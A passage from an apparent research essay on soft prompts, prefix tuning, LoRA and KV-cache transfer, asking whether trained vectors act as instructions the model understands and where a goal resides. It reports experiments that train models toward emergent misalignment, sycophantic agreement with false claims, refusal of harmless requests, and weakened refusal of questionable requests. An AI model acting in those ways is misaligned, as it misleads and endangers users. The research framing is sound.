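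The higher score with many phrasings is weaker evidence of the same ability, because those phrasings included negated ones with the preferred and rejected replies swapped. Training had therefore already taught Gemma how to respond to "not" in front of that word.

Two words together were harder, closing only 52% of the gap on average with one training phrasing. Some combinations are awkward for anyone, such as a flattering refusal, but Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found the same weakness with two properties that a person would have little trouble combining. Using Mistral 7B, they trained one word for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to young children. The children's word closed 69% of the gap alone, but 23% next to the word for short answers. The answers were still fairly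 short, averaging 82 words compared with 53 for the short word alone.

Park and colleagues also put "not" and "anti-" in front of the children's word. In their one worked example, a question about how computers process language, the answers became steadily more technical. They conclude that the model had learned a position on a scale, which words like "not" can adjust. But the rejected replies in their training data were highly technical, so training had already shown the model both ends of that scale.

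Training on combinations helps. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, one for shorter answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for answers that were more probable according to a stronger Gemini model. Some training examples combined two or all three words. When the researchers asked for all three qualities at once, 67% of the answers met the probability condition, 47% had more numbers and 39% were shorter. Five written examples in the prompt did much better on numbers (87%) but much worse on probability (24%).

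The model did not learn the word for the third property as just another way of asking for brevity, even though the property has no obvious English name and short answers often had it. When the request was for a numerical and more probable answer, only 4% of the answers came out shorter.

### The same behaviour with and without a good description

Unlike four bare vectors at the start of the input, all these words appeared inside a sentence. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* compares the two arrangements directly, using the soft prompt that imitates "Be concise" on Gemma 3 4B.

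The vectors removed 97% of the divergence from the written instruction when they were simply placed before the user's message. But the model gave poor answers when asked what the instruction at the start of the message meant. The best was "You asked me to summarize your initial instruction in a concise way." Others were "Rewrite." and a claim that the instruction was equivalent to "Continue the text".

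For the comparison, training placed the vectors in randomly chosen frames: "Be ___", "Act ___", "Please ___", "You should ___", and sometimes no words at all. These vectors closed 99% of the divergence, so the behaviour was almost the same. Every description was now right, and the top one was exactly "Be concise." *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that framing also helped with a soft prompt that makes the model give wrong answers.

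When the model was given a soft prompt for answering in Spanish and asked to describe it without a frame, all its attempts were in Spanish. With frames, it answered in English, "Please respond in Spanish." The Spanish descriptions are not strong evidence against uptake, because a model following a written instruction to answer in Spanish might also describe that instruction in Spanish. The English description is better evidence for uptake, because the model stated the request without carrying it out, as it had when it listed ten synonyms for a word used to request one sentence.

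The study also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activations at a layer into a limited number of active features. Researchers label a feature by examining which texts activate it. At layer 17, the written instruction "Be concise" activated 532 features, including ones for summaries and brevity. The unframed vectors activated 5 of these, mostly features that respond to noise and anomalies. The framed vectors activated 36, including the ones for brevity. For Spanish, the written instruction activated 210 features. The unframed vectors activated 10 of these, and the framed vectors activated 27.

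The framed vectors therefore got closer to the instruction, but they still shared only 7% of its features. The count of 5 is also unreliable, because the tool had learned to describe activations from ordinary text, and its error on the unframed vectors for "Be concise" was roughly 50 times its error on random tokens. It may have missed whatever those vectors were doing, so the low overlap is better evidence that their route through the network was unusual than that it was unrelated to brevity.

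The frame may make so much difference partly because it does some of the instructing. In "Be ___", the written word makes the phrase a command, and the vectors need only supply its content. One feature that responds to imperative verbs was active for the framed vectors in both tests. If the frame does supply the command, the framed vectors are less like an instruction than like the word "concise", which isn't an instruction by itself either.

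A third soft prompt imitated a change made without words. The study pushed the model's activations in a direction that produces brooding literary prose, and trained vectors to match the result. Here the unframed vectors matched the behaviour better, closing 76% of the divergence, compared with 66% for the framed ones. The framed vectors were again easier for the model to describe, with answers such as "Emulate J.G. Ballard." But other answers included "Be like a Bijagalese windjammer" and a reference to someone called Iaeb Jagthos, who doesn't seem to exist. The model can evidently produce a crisp command when it has no clear content to report, so there is reason to be cautious about the good descriptions too.

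The comparison covers only one small model and a handful of behaviours. Still, for "Be concise", two soft prompts produced nearly the same answers, but the model could put only one of the prompts into words. That is hard to reconcile with any view that behaviour alone determines whether the model takes a soft prompt as something said to it.

### Frames that aren't sentences

Surrounding text can help even when it isn't a phrase like "Be ___". *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tests ten vectors that make a small model add or multiply whatever numbers follow, with nothing in the text saying which to do. When asked about the vectors alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When the vectors were followed by numbers, as in training, it often got the task right. For example, when asked for "the task prompt" with 53 and 93 after the vectors,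 it wrote a question about the sum of the two numbers and then answered it with 146.

That description could be the model's report of an instruction in the vectors, or it could be a reasonable guess from the numbers and the answer the vectors were already making probable. The descriptions also didn't always match the performance. With the vectors for adding one-digit numbers, the model gave the right answer 96% of the time, yet it often described the task as continuing a sequence.

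Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They told a model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then froze a copy of the model without that instruction and trained 128 vectors to make the same numbers probable, using data that never mentioned animals. The vectors took the place of the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.

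There is a mathematical reason to expect the animal to be recoverable. Let $s^*$ be the original instruction and $s$ any other system prompt. The average loss on an unlimited supply of such data is

$$L(s)=\text{constant}+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is never negative, and it is zero only if they match. Hu and colleagues show that two different written prompts almost never match exactly, so the original instruction fits the numbers better than any other text. Gradient descent on vectors doesn't have to find that instruction, but anything that fits equally well has to affect the numbers in the same way.

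After training, they asked the model to reply with its system prompt and nothing else. Of the 20 prompts they recovered, 18 named the right animal. One prompt from the cat data began by describing an enthusiastic assistant "with a profound love for cats". When they used the recovered texts as ordinary system prompts, the model named the animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the original instruction and about 5% with the default prompt.

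The model often replied with a generic system prompt or repeated the question, so the descriptions were not plain self-report. Hu and colleagues generated replies a sentence at a time, tested each candidate on the number data and kept the best, using as many as 768 candidates for one result. But selection can't explain everything, because the model had to generate candidates that mention cats before any could be selected. Seven methods that searched for a good prompt without asking the model about a soft prompt never named the animal, in 20 runs each. The vectors must have enabled the model to produce the right description, though not reliably.

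These vectors had no English frame, but they sat where instructions appeared in the model's training, which may have had some of the same effect as "Be ___". The experiment also used a larger model and 32 times as many vectors as the one on conciseness, so the position may not explain the different result. Either way, if the developer wants to be able to ask the model about her vectors, she should train them where requests usually appear in the model's input.

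### Models can describe changes to their weights

Self-description alone can't show that a model learned something as an instruction, because models can also describe behaviours trained into their weights. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on behaviours without describing them. As Hewitt and colleagues summarise the result, a model trained on risky bets also became more likely to use words such as "risky" in describing that behaviour. The answers were mostly more structured than Gemma's free descriptions of its made-up words.

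Researchers can strengthen a model's ability to report how fine-tuning changed it. Hu and colleagues describe methods that do this by training one shared add-on, called an introspection adapter, across many fine-tuned models. With such an adapter, a model might describe a LoRA update for brevity as well as it described the framed vectors.

People can also describe their dispositions. A vain man may know that he is vain, perhaps from noticing what he does, but if he is accurate he won't say that somebody told him to be vain. So a report like "You asked me to keep my answers short" may be more useful than "My answers are short."

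The experiments on soft prompts can't separate these two reports, because their questions presuppose the second. Hu and colleagues asked for a system prompt. The shorter account of the framing study gives its question as "what did I just tell you to make you behave this way?" A model that only had a habit of brevity might answer "Be concise" to that, since it is the instruction that best fits its behaviour. A fair comparison would put the same question to a LoRA-tuned model with no brevity instruction in its context. If that model also named an instruction, the answers would reflect how the model behaves, not whether it had been told to behave that way. A neutral question, such as why the last answer was so short, would also help, especially if the model could reply that it didn't know.

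Hu and colleagues found one difference between training vectors and training weights on the same kind of data. When they fine-tuned models on the number lists with LoRA, the preference for the animal often did not transfer. Two Llama 3 models barely changed, although soft prompts trained for them on the same kind of data reliably revealed the animal. Training only the embedding table produced the preference even in those two models. They suggest that training the embeddings lets the fixed words at the start of every conversation act as a learned system prompt.

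Where the trained parameters act may affect what gradient descent finds, and parameters near the input may be more likely to end up doing what a prompt would do. If so, there is a stronger case for treating soft prompts as instructions than for treating LoRA updates that way. The boundary between instruction and disposition also becomes harder to draw, since the embedding table acts near the input but is part of the weights.

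### Contrary instructions

A model's reports about a soft prompt are only one sign that it takes the prompt as something said to it, and they are the easiest sign to get by luck or guessing. Another sign would be that a different request can override the prompt, as can happen with any request that someone has understood. None of the experiments above tests trained vectors against a contrary written instruction, apart from negating a made-up word within its own sentence.

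The closest evidence comes from a robot test in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*. Trained vectors raised a frozen control model's success at turning on a tap from 5% to 31.7%. But the model could already open a drawer 30% of the time, and vectors trained on ten demonstrations of that task lowered its success to 21.7%. Stopping the training early raised it to 45%, while LoRA reached between 67% and 78%. The study concludes that a soft prompt acts as an "override", replacing what the model would have done even where that was better. Each figure comes from 60 attempts, so the drop amounts to five fewer successes and may be partly chance. A model that took the soft prompt as an instruction could also do worse than usual by faithfully following a bad one. The test gave the model no second instruction to weigh against the soft prompt.

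The developer could run the missing experiment with the two soft prompts for "Be concise". They suit it well because they nearly match the written words in ordinary use, so neither should win or lose merely by being stronger. She would need the written prompt for comparison, a LoRA update trained to give answers of the same length, and the plain model. She would then add sentences like these to the user's message:

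| Added sentence | If the vectors work as an understood request | If they only make answers end sooner |
|---|---|---|
| "Write at least 300 words." | Longer answers, or a mention of the conflict | Longer answers, perhaps falling short of 300 |
| "Ignore what I said earlier about length." | Answers return to their normal length | Answers stay short |
| "The length limit is only for recipes." | Short recipes, normal answers otherwise | Short answers to everything |

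The first sentence is the obvious one to try but probably the least informative. It pushes towards long answers whatever the vectors are doing, and the result may be a compromise either way. The other two don't ask for any particular length. They refer to an earlier request, so they should help only if the model treats something as an earlier request.

Even then, the model could take "Ignore what I said earlier about length" as a hint that the user likes long answers. The experiment therefore needs the LoRA update and the plain model for comparison. If the sentence lengthens their answers just as much, it isn't cancelling anything. The experiment also needs the written prompt in case the sentence has little effect, since a small model may be bad at dropping even a request it has plainly understood.

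The most interesting result would be if the model could cancel the framed vectors but not the unframed ones. Two quite different signs of uptake, describing a soft prompt and cancelling it, would then agree, and the descriptions would look much less like guesses. If the model could cancel both or neither, its ability to describe a soft prompt would be a poor guide to how it treats that prompt.

Declining is harder to test. When the developer trains vectors on a set of target answers, every refusal raises the loss, so gradient descent will favour vectors that the model doesn't decline, at least on questions like those in the training set. Nordby's finding that a soft prompt made a chat model more willing to comply with questionable requests fits this. Training the vectors to imitate a written prompt wouldn't solve the problem. If the model sometimes refuses the written request, training will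 make the vectors reproduce those refusals as part of the behaviour.

She would have to test the model on questions unlike those in training. Suppose she trains vectors to make the model agree with the user, using only questions of taste, and then a user claims that it is safe to double the dose of a heart medicine. A model with a written instruction to agree may set it aside here. A model with the vectors may stop agreeing too, but this would be weak evidence that it treats them as an instruction, since a model with a LoRA update may also stop simply because its training didn't cover such claims. The evidence would be stronger if the model disagreed and added, without being questioned about its instructions, that it had been asked to agree but wouldn't do so about this.

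## Whether the goal belongs to the weights, the vectors or both together

If a model refused to agree about the heart medicine and explained that someone had asked it to agree, it would be treating agreement as someone else's goal. But it isn't obvious what counts as "the model". The frozen network existed before the developer's vectors and works without them, while the vectors do nothing on their own. The goal could belong to the network, to the vectors, to both together, or only to the developer.

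### One network, two prefixes

Suppose a company runs a single frozen network for two customers. Anna's prefix makes answers short and Ben's makes them long. They both ask a question at the same moment, and the software puts the two requests in one batch. The same chip applies the same weights to both requests, but Anna gets a one-sentence answer and Ben gets a full page.

Li and Liang recommended prefix tuning for this kind of service. Each user would have a prefix trained only on that user's data, and the operator could add or remove users by adding or deleting prefixes. They thought different users' adapters couldn't share a batch, but LoRA updates can, so the puzzle also arises for changes to the weights.

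Someone who wants both to finish a report and to go to bed has conflicting goals, because they have to give up some of one to get more of the other. It would be strange to say the same of the network, because Anna's text in the batch never attends to Ben's prefix and neither prefix weakens the other.

If the prefixes are instructions, two prefixes with opposing goals may create no conflict in the network, just as a waiter has no conflict when one table asks for no salt and another for extra salt. Each request covers one plate, and the wishes belong to the diners. But the waiter knows about both requests and could compare them, whereas no part of the network's computation has access to both prefixes. That makes it harder to think of the network as one agent serving two people.

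The other way to avoid a conflict is to count each pairing of network and prefix as a separate model. Anna's model is then brief and Ben's is long-winded, while the network they share is neither. Lester and colleagues count this way when they write that training several prompts for one task creates separate "models" that share their main parameters. They put the word in quotation marks and were interested in combining the models' votes, but it is still a natural way to count.

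Philosophers have begun to ask a more general question: if a language model had mental states, what would they belong to? Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review several candidates in *Where is the Mind?*. The hardware is a poor candidate because one chip handles many conversations and a single conversation may move between servers. The model in the abstract, defined by its design and weights, is also a poor candidate because it behaves too differently from one conversation to the next. A better candidate is the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in a single conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" tied to a conversation's thread of memory. The main difference is that Chalmers's thread can survive a switch to another model partway through the conversation, while a virtual instance can't.

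Counting the bearers of a disposition in a batch would be harder if they had to be conscious. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, considers chips that interweave the computations for many chats. He finds it coherent to say either that many minds could exist there or that at most one could, and he sees no clear way to decide. A disposition to give short answers doesn't require consciousness, so we can count its bearers without settling that question.

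If each conversation counts as a separate bearer of the goal, Anna and Ben have different bearers, as we would want, but Anna also gets a new one every time she opens a chat, even though her prefix hasn't changed. That seems to divide a disposition too finely. Her prefix and the network together have a standing tendency to be brief, which each chat can reveal, just as a fall can reveal that a glass is fragile. A desire may be different. On Stalnaker's definition, what someone is disposed to do because of a desire depends on what they believe, and much of what the system has learned about Anna's present question exists only in the current chat. So the disposition could belong to the prefix and network together, while any desire belonged to each conversation.

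Beckmann and Butlin give a good reason to think that a goal stored in the cache may be the network's own, rather than something foreign that it consults. In an experiment they describe, Claude, Anthropic's model, had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the new line. Attention then carried this information forward through the cache and steered each word towards that ending. Claude formed the plan itself, and the plan still reached later words through the cache.

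The same mechanism gives a prefix a large and constant influence. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that in Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate connections to earlier positions, one for each of 100 positions in each of 8 heads in each of 80 layers. If Anna's prefix occupied four of those positions, it would supply 2,560 of the connections. But unlike the rabbit plan, which the network produced in response to a request, the prefix carries a goal that the network had no part in setting, which is to be brief with Anna.

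### A key and its lock

Jennifer McKitrick argues in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) that some dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings. For example, a key loses its power to open a particular door if someone changes the lock, even though the key itself is unchanged. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, gives McKitrick's definition: a disposition is extrinsic if a thing has it but a perfect duplicate of the thing might not.

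By this test, the network in Anna's service has an extrinsic disposition to be brief, because an exact copy without her prefix would give answers of ordinary length. Her prefix also has an extrinsic power, since the same numbers in front of a different network would probably produce nonsense. The prefix is more like the key than the network is, because it was made for one particular network, and replacing that network would make it useless without changing its numbers.

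The batch makes this idea hard to apply to the network. A key sits in one lock at a time, but the network is in Anna's surroundings and Ben's at once, so whether it would answer a question briefly depends on who asks.

Philosophers who think all dispositions are intrinsic have a reply that also solves this problem. They can count the surroundings among the conditions in which a disposition shows itself. The key, wherever it is, is disposed to open any door whose lock has the right shape. Similarly, the network is disposed to answer briefly when Anna's prefix comes first and at length when Ben's does. Any exact copy of the network has both dispositions, and they don't conflict, just as water's tendency to freeze in the cold doesn't conflict with its tendency to boil in the heat.

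This reply is probably the most serious objection to calling the network's brevity extrinsic, but it credits the network with far too many dispositions. The network was disposed to be brief with Anna's prefix before anybody trained that prefix, and it has a similar disposition for every other prefix that anybody could train, including ones that would make it flatter or insult users. A network that has all these dispositions equally doesn't have brevity as a goal in any useful sense. When the company loaded Anna's prefix, it changed what the running system would do, and the reply leaves that change out of the disposition.

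Park, like Lewis and others, holds that dispositions are intrinsic. One of his reasons is that a thing would still have dispositions if it were the only thing in the world. Suppose the company deletes every copy of the network but keeps Anna's prefix on a disk. On Park's view, the file could still be disposed to shorten the network's answers if the two were ever combined again. It seems acceptable to say that the file keeps this disposition, since a key in a drawer can still fit a lock, but it would be bizarre to say that the file still has the goal of answering briefly.

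The case better fits Lewis's point in *Finkish Dispositions*, following Martin, that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things are each disposed to respond to the other and produce the response together. The network and the prefix produce a short answer only in combination. But Anna's question is also necessary, so partnership alone doesn't settle what counts as part of the goal's bearer. We can include the prefix and leave out the question because the prefix stays the same while the questions change. By this reasoning, a written prompt that stays the same across questions would belong to the bearer as much as the prefix does.

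### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a mind can include things outside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address and sets off. Inga remembers the address and sets off. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because he relies on the notebook as Inga relies on her memory.

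Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it, can easily use it and trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted its contents at some point, though they are unsure whether this is necessary. They don't think that everything a person consults is part of the person's mind.

Anna's prefix fits most of these conditions well. The software loads it every time, and the network attends to it in every layer without looking anything up. Nothing in the ordinary computation checks whether the prefix is right. It fits the last condition poorly, because the network never considered and accepted the prefix. Training fitted the prefix to the network, and the developer approved the result.

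If we treat the prefix as a notebook, the batch is a reason to count two bearers. If Otto read two notebooks with contradictory entries at once, and went to two museums without either notebook affecting his use of the other, it would be more natural to say that there were two Ottos.

But Otto had a mind before he had a notebook. He already wanted to see the exhibition, and the notebook supplied a belief that helped him get there. If the frozen network has no wants, a prefix can't extend them. The notebook argument may help settle what belongs to an agent once we know there is one, but it can't show that a network and some vectors make up an agent. This is more damaging than the objection that the network never accepted the prefix, since Clark and Chalmers were ready to drop the acceptance condition.

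The comparison also applies to a written "Be concise" that the company puts in front of every question. An employee may keep the office rules pinned above her desk and consult them all day. Perhaps the sheet is part of her memory of the rules, but that doesn't make the rules' aims her own. She may follow the dress code only because she wants to keep her job. A prefix could work this way too, as a record of what Anna wants for a system whose own aim is to please her. This would be the case if a model had one stable underlying goal, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest it might. The prefix would then be part of the system, but brevity would still be Anna's goal.

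### Taking the goal out again

If Anna closes her account, the company deletes her prefix and the network then behaves exactly as it did before she joined. Someone might conclude that brevity was never the network's disposition, because real dispositions are harder to lose.

Ostermann and colleagues include reversibility among eight criteria for comparing ways to adapt a model. They think it is usually trivial to assess, because fine-tuning is hard to reverse and methods that leave the model intact are easy to reverse. But how hard a change is to reverse often depends on what the engineers have kept. They can detach a LoRA update as easily as a prefix if they store it separately, but not if they merge it into the weights and lose the separate copy. Even full fine-tuning is easy to undo if they still have the original weights. Apart from rounding, merging a LoRA update doesn't change how the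 model behaves, so it would be odd if merging turned an instruction into a disposition.

People also lose dispositions quickly. A man who is bad-tempered when hungry may be pleasant ten minutes after lunch, but he really was bad-tempered before it. So the brevity being easy to remove is only weak evidence against calling it a disposition.

Deleting the prefix shows that the brevity depended on it, but not that the goal belonged to the prefix, since removing a car's spark plugs also stops the car. To learn more, researchers would have to put the prefix into another model and see whether it produces the same behaviour there.

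### Moving the cache between models

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, ran this kind of test on behaviours that LoRA had trained into the weights. They used three models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each model they trained a separate LoRA update for each of 12 behaviours, which they sorted into three groups:

- conventions, such as always answering in German, writing without capital letters or refusing harmless requests
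- traits, including agreement with users' false claims and a general tendency to give harmful answers
- abilities, such as turning shipping records into a house format or Hungarian spelling into phonetic symbols

The harmful tendency came from training models on bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Such narrow training can also make a model's answers harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

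A tuned model and its original have the same layout, so either can use the other's KV cache. Loos and Eberle ran a prompt through the tuned model, gave the stored keys and values to the original model, and let the original choose the words of the answer. They also did the reverse, giving the tuned model a cache from the original. In broad terms, the results were as follows:

| Behaviour | Original weights with the tuned model's cache | Tuned weights with the original model's cache |
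|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Mostly present | Mostly gone |
| Traits | Present to a substantial degree | Mostly gone |
| Abilities | Mostly absent | Mostly present |

There were exceptions. In Qwen2.5, the habit of avoiding capitals moved only about halfway. Llama kept reasoning step by step whichever cache it had, probably because the original model already did so fairly often. The phonetic ability partly moved with the cache.

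After training on bad medical advice, 7.2% of Qwen2.5's answers were misaligned. The original model gave no misaligned answers by itself, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the tuned model's cache.

The 4.8% rate of misaligned answers comes from the most extensive version of the exchange. The original model chose each word, but the tuned model then processed that word and supplied its keys and values for the cache. The tuned weights were therefore in use throughout the answer, so the figure does not measure how often the original model would give misaligned answers when working alone from a saved cache.

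In a more limited version, Loos and Eberle transferred the cache for the whole prompt except its last token. On the Qwen models, giving the original model the tuned model's cache didn't make it misaligned. But giving the tuned model the original's cache for the same positions removed its misalignment. So in that test the behaviour required both the tuned cache and the tuned weights.

An earlier experiment by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, which Loos and Eberle describe, is closer to the developer's case. Zhao's group fine-tuned a model to give terse answers, then replaced the keys and values at every position before the user's question with those of the original model. The tuned model went back to writing long answers. Its fine-tuned weights were unchanged, so brevity apparently depended on how those weights processed the text before the question.

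In a left-to-right model, a fixed system prompt puts the same tokens at the start of every conversation. The tuned weights therefore produce the same keys and values there every time, in the positions a trained prefix would occupy. Loos and Eberle found more evidence of this when they transferred the cache one token at a time. For several behaviours in Qwen2.5, including answering in German, much of the shift towards the tuned model had happened by the end of the system prompt. Another shift came from the fixed tokens just before the answer, and the user's words mattered less. Loos and Eberle suggest that training "writes" a behaviour into positions that are identical in all the training examples.

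This suggests that the developer could train a LoRA update for brevity, run the fixed system prompt through the tuned model, and save the keys and values. She could then discard the update and use the saved keys and values as a prefix for the original model. The token-by-token results measure how the original model's probabilities shift along answers already written, so they don't guarantee that it would write short answers by itself. If it did, the brevity first learned as a change to the weights would now come from a prefix in the context.

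In these exchanges, cache inheritance worked well between a model and its own fine-tuned version, and the answers that Loos and Eberle checked for coherence were generally about as coherent as without the exchange. This qualifies Beckmann and Butlin's claim that a new model can't inherit an old cache because keys and values are meaningful only relative to the model that computed them. The claim is still plausible for unrelated models.

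### What happens with stronger training

The results depend heavily on how hard the training pushes. Loos and Eberle mostly used LoRA with a learning rate, or step size, of 0.00001. They tested other rates with the German habit in Qwen2.5, transferring all but the last token of the prompt's cache:

| Training | Learning rate | German answers, tuned weights with original cache | German answers, original weights with tuned cache |
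|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.00001 | About 0% | 78–97% |
| LoRA | 0.0002 | 86% | 78–97% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 92% | 72% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00003 | 97% | 21% |

The LoRA range covers learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0002. At 0.0004, the figure fell to 32% partway through the run, before training became unstable. With gentle training, the tuned model needs its own cache to produce German. With stronger LoRA training, either the cache or the weights alone can produce it. After the strongest full fine-tuning, the cache carries little of the habit, and the weights produce it mainly while the model writes.

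Full fine-tuning also weakened the result for misalignment. When Loos and Eberle transferred the prompt's cache from fully fine-tuned models to the original model, at most 1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 5–8% for the tuned models. The models were also small and the behaviours narrow. The original models could already produce all the conventions when asked in writing, which may be why a cache was enough to bring them out. The abilities generally required something the original lacked, such as a labelling system that appeared only in the training data.

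The prefixes in ReasonCACHE suggest that a cache can carry an ability if it is trained to do so. So although ordinary fine-tuning tends to put traits in the cache and abilities in the weights, other training could divide them differently.

Even with these limits, the experiments undermine an easy contrast between the developer's LoRA update and her vectors, because they show that training the weights can also work through the context slot. Beckmann and Butlin similarly note that a simple LoRA update can learn to add one fixed vector to the activations in every case, which is the same as steering.

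It doesn't follow that the LoRA update is an instruction. A man might write "be brief" on his hand every morning and follow the note all day. If someone washes it off at noon, he rambles in the afternoon. The note explains how he keeps his answers short, but he also has a lasting habit of writing it. The tuned weights are like the man because they produce the relevant keys and values afresh whenever the model runs, while a saved prefix is like the note because somebody else has to put it there. If the goal belongs to whatever would restore it after someone wiped the cache, then the LoRA model has its own goal, and Anna's goal belongs to a system that includes the company's software, which reloads her prefix.

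### Changing a goal's form

Context distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher that has a written prompt $c$ in its context, lets the developer move a goal deliberately. The student can have changed weights $\theta'$ or the old weights and a trained cache $Z$. In a basic form of the method, the two losses are

$$\mathbb{E}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c,x)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\big),\qquad \mathbb{E}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c,x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid Z,x)\big)$$

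where $x$ is the rest of the conversation so far. The two losses have the same teacher and the same measure of success, and they differ only in where training stores the result.

Suppose the developer distils "Be concise" into the weights and the loss reaches zero for every possible conversation. The new model would then behave exactly like one with the instruction in its context. It would give short answers, and it would stop giving them if the user cancelled the request. If the user asked what it had been told, it would also report an instruction to be concise, although its context contained none.

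Such a model would have a disposition because of where the goal is stored, but the disposition would be to act as if it had been given an instruction. By most behavioural tests of uptake, it would belong with the written prompt. The goal would be almost the same after the move, except that nobody would have told this model anything.

Real distillation falls short of this, and the shortfall may matter more than its size suggests. The loss is averaged over the training conversations, so if these contain only ordinary questions, training does little to make the student copy what the teacher would do when someone cancels the request or asks about it. For example, with the unframed vectors that imitated "Be concise", Gemma still gave short answers, much as it did with the written words, but couldn't say what instruction it was following.

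Eyuboglu and colleagues trained caches, which they call Cartridges, to store documents. A cache trained only on a document's own text could recite it and do little else, while one trained on varied conversations about the document was far more useful. In one test, they trained a small cache on a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few written resources. The model translated from Kalamang into English better with this cache than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its context. The choice of training conversations matters for goals too. If the goal is to give short answers, training only on examples of short answers would be like training only on the document's text. The developer should also include conversations in which the user asks for an exception, changes her mind or wants to know why the answers are so short.

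Even then, a goal stored as a cache may not combine with others as written instructions do. Eyuboglu and colleagues reported that separately trained Cartridges could work together when placed side by side. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) found the opposite in *Cartridges at Scale*, using 20 caches that each stored one fictional patient's medical notes. With only the right cache loaded, the model answered 73.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. With all 20 loaded, it scored 26.0%, below the 37.5% it scored with no notes. When they trained the caches to work alongside one another, the score with all 20 rose to 77.8%.

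These experiments didn't test goals, and two prefixes for style might interfere with each other less than 20 sets of medical notes do. But the result suggests that a cache's effect can depend on which other trained vectors are present. If Anna and Ben shared a chat and the software loaded both prefixes, the model might do something that neither prefix would produce alone, rather than receive two clear wishes and choose between them.

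The forms differ more clearly when the network changes. Beckmann and Butlin explain that when a conversation moves to another server, the software normally rebuilds the cache by processing the transcript again. With a written prompt, this works even if the new server runs a different model, because that model can compute its own cache from the words. Anna's prefix can't be rebuilt this way because it didn't come from text. The software has to copy the prefix's numbers, as it copies the weights, and they will be as useless to an unrelated network as a LoRA update would be.

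If the company replaces its network next year, it can give the new one the words "Be concise" and probably get short answers on the first day. To do the same with Anna's prefix, the developer would have to train it again, using her old examples or a written description of what she wanted. The new vectors would then get the goal from those examples or that description, not from the old vectors.
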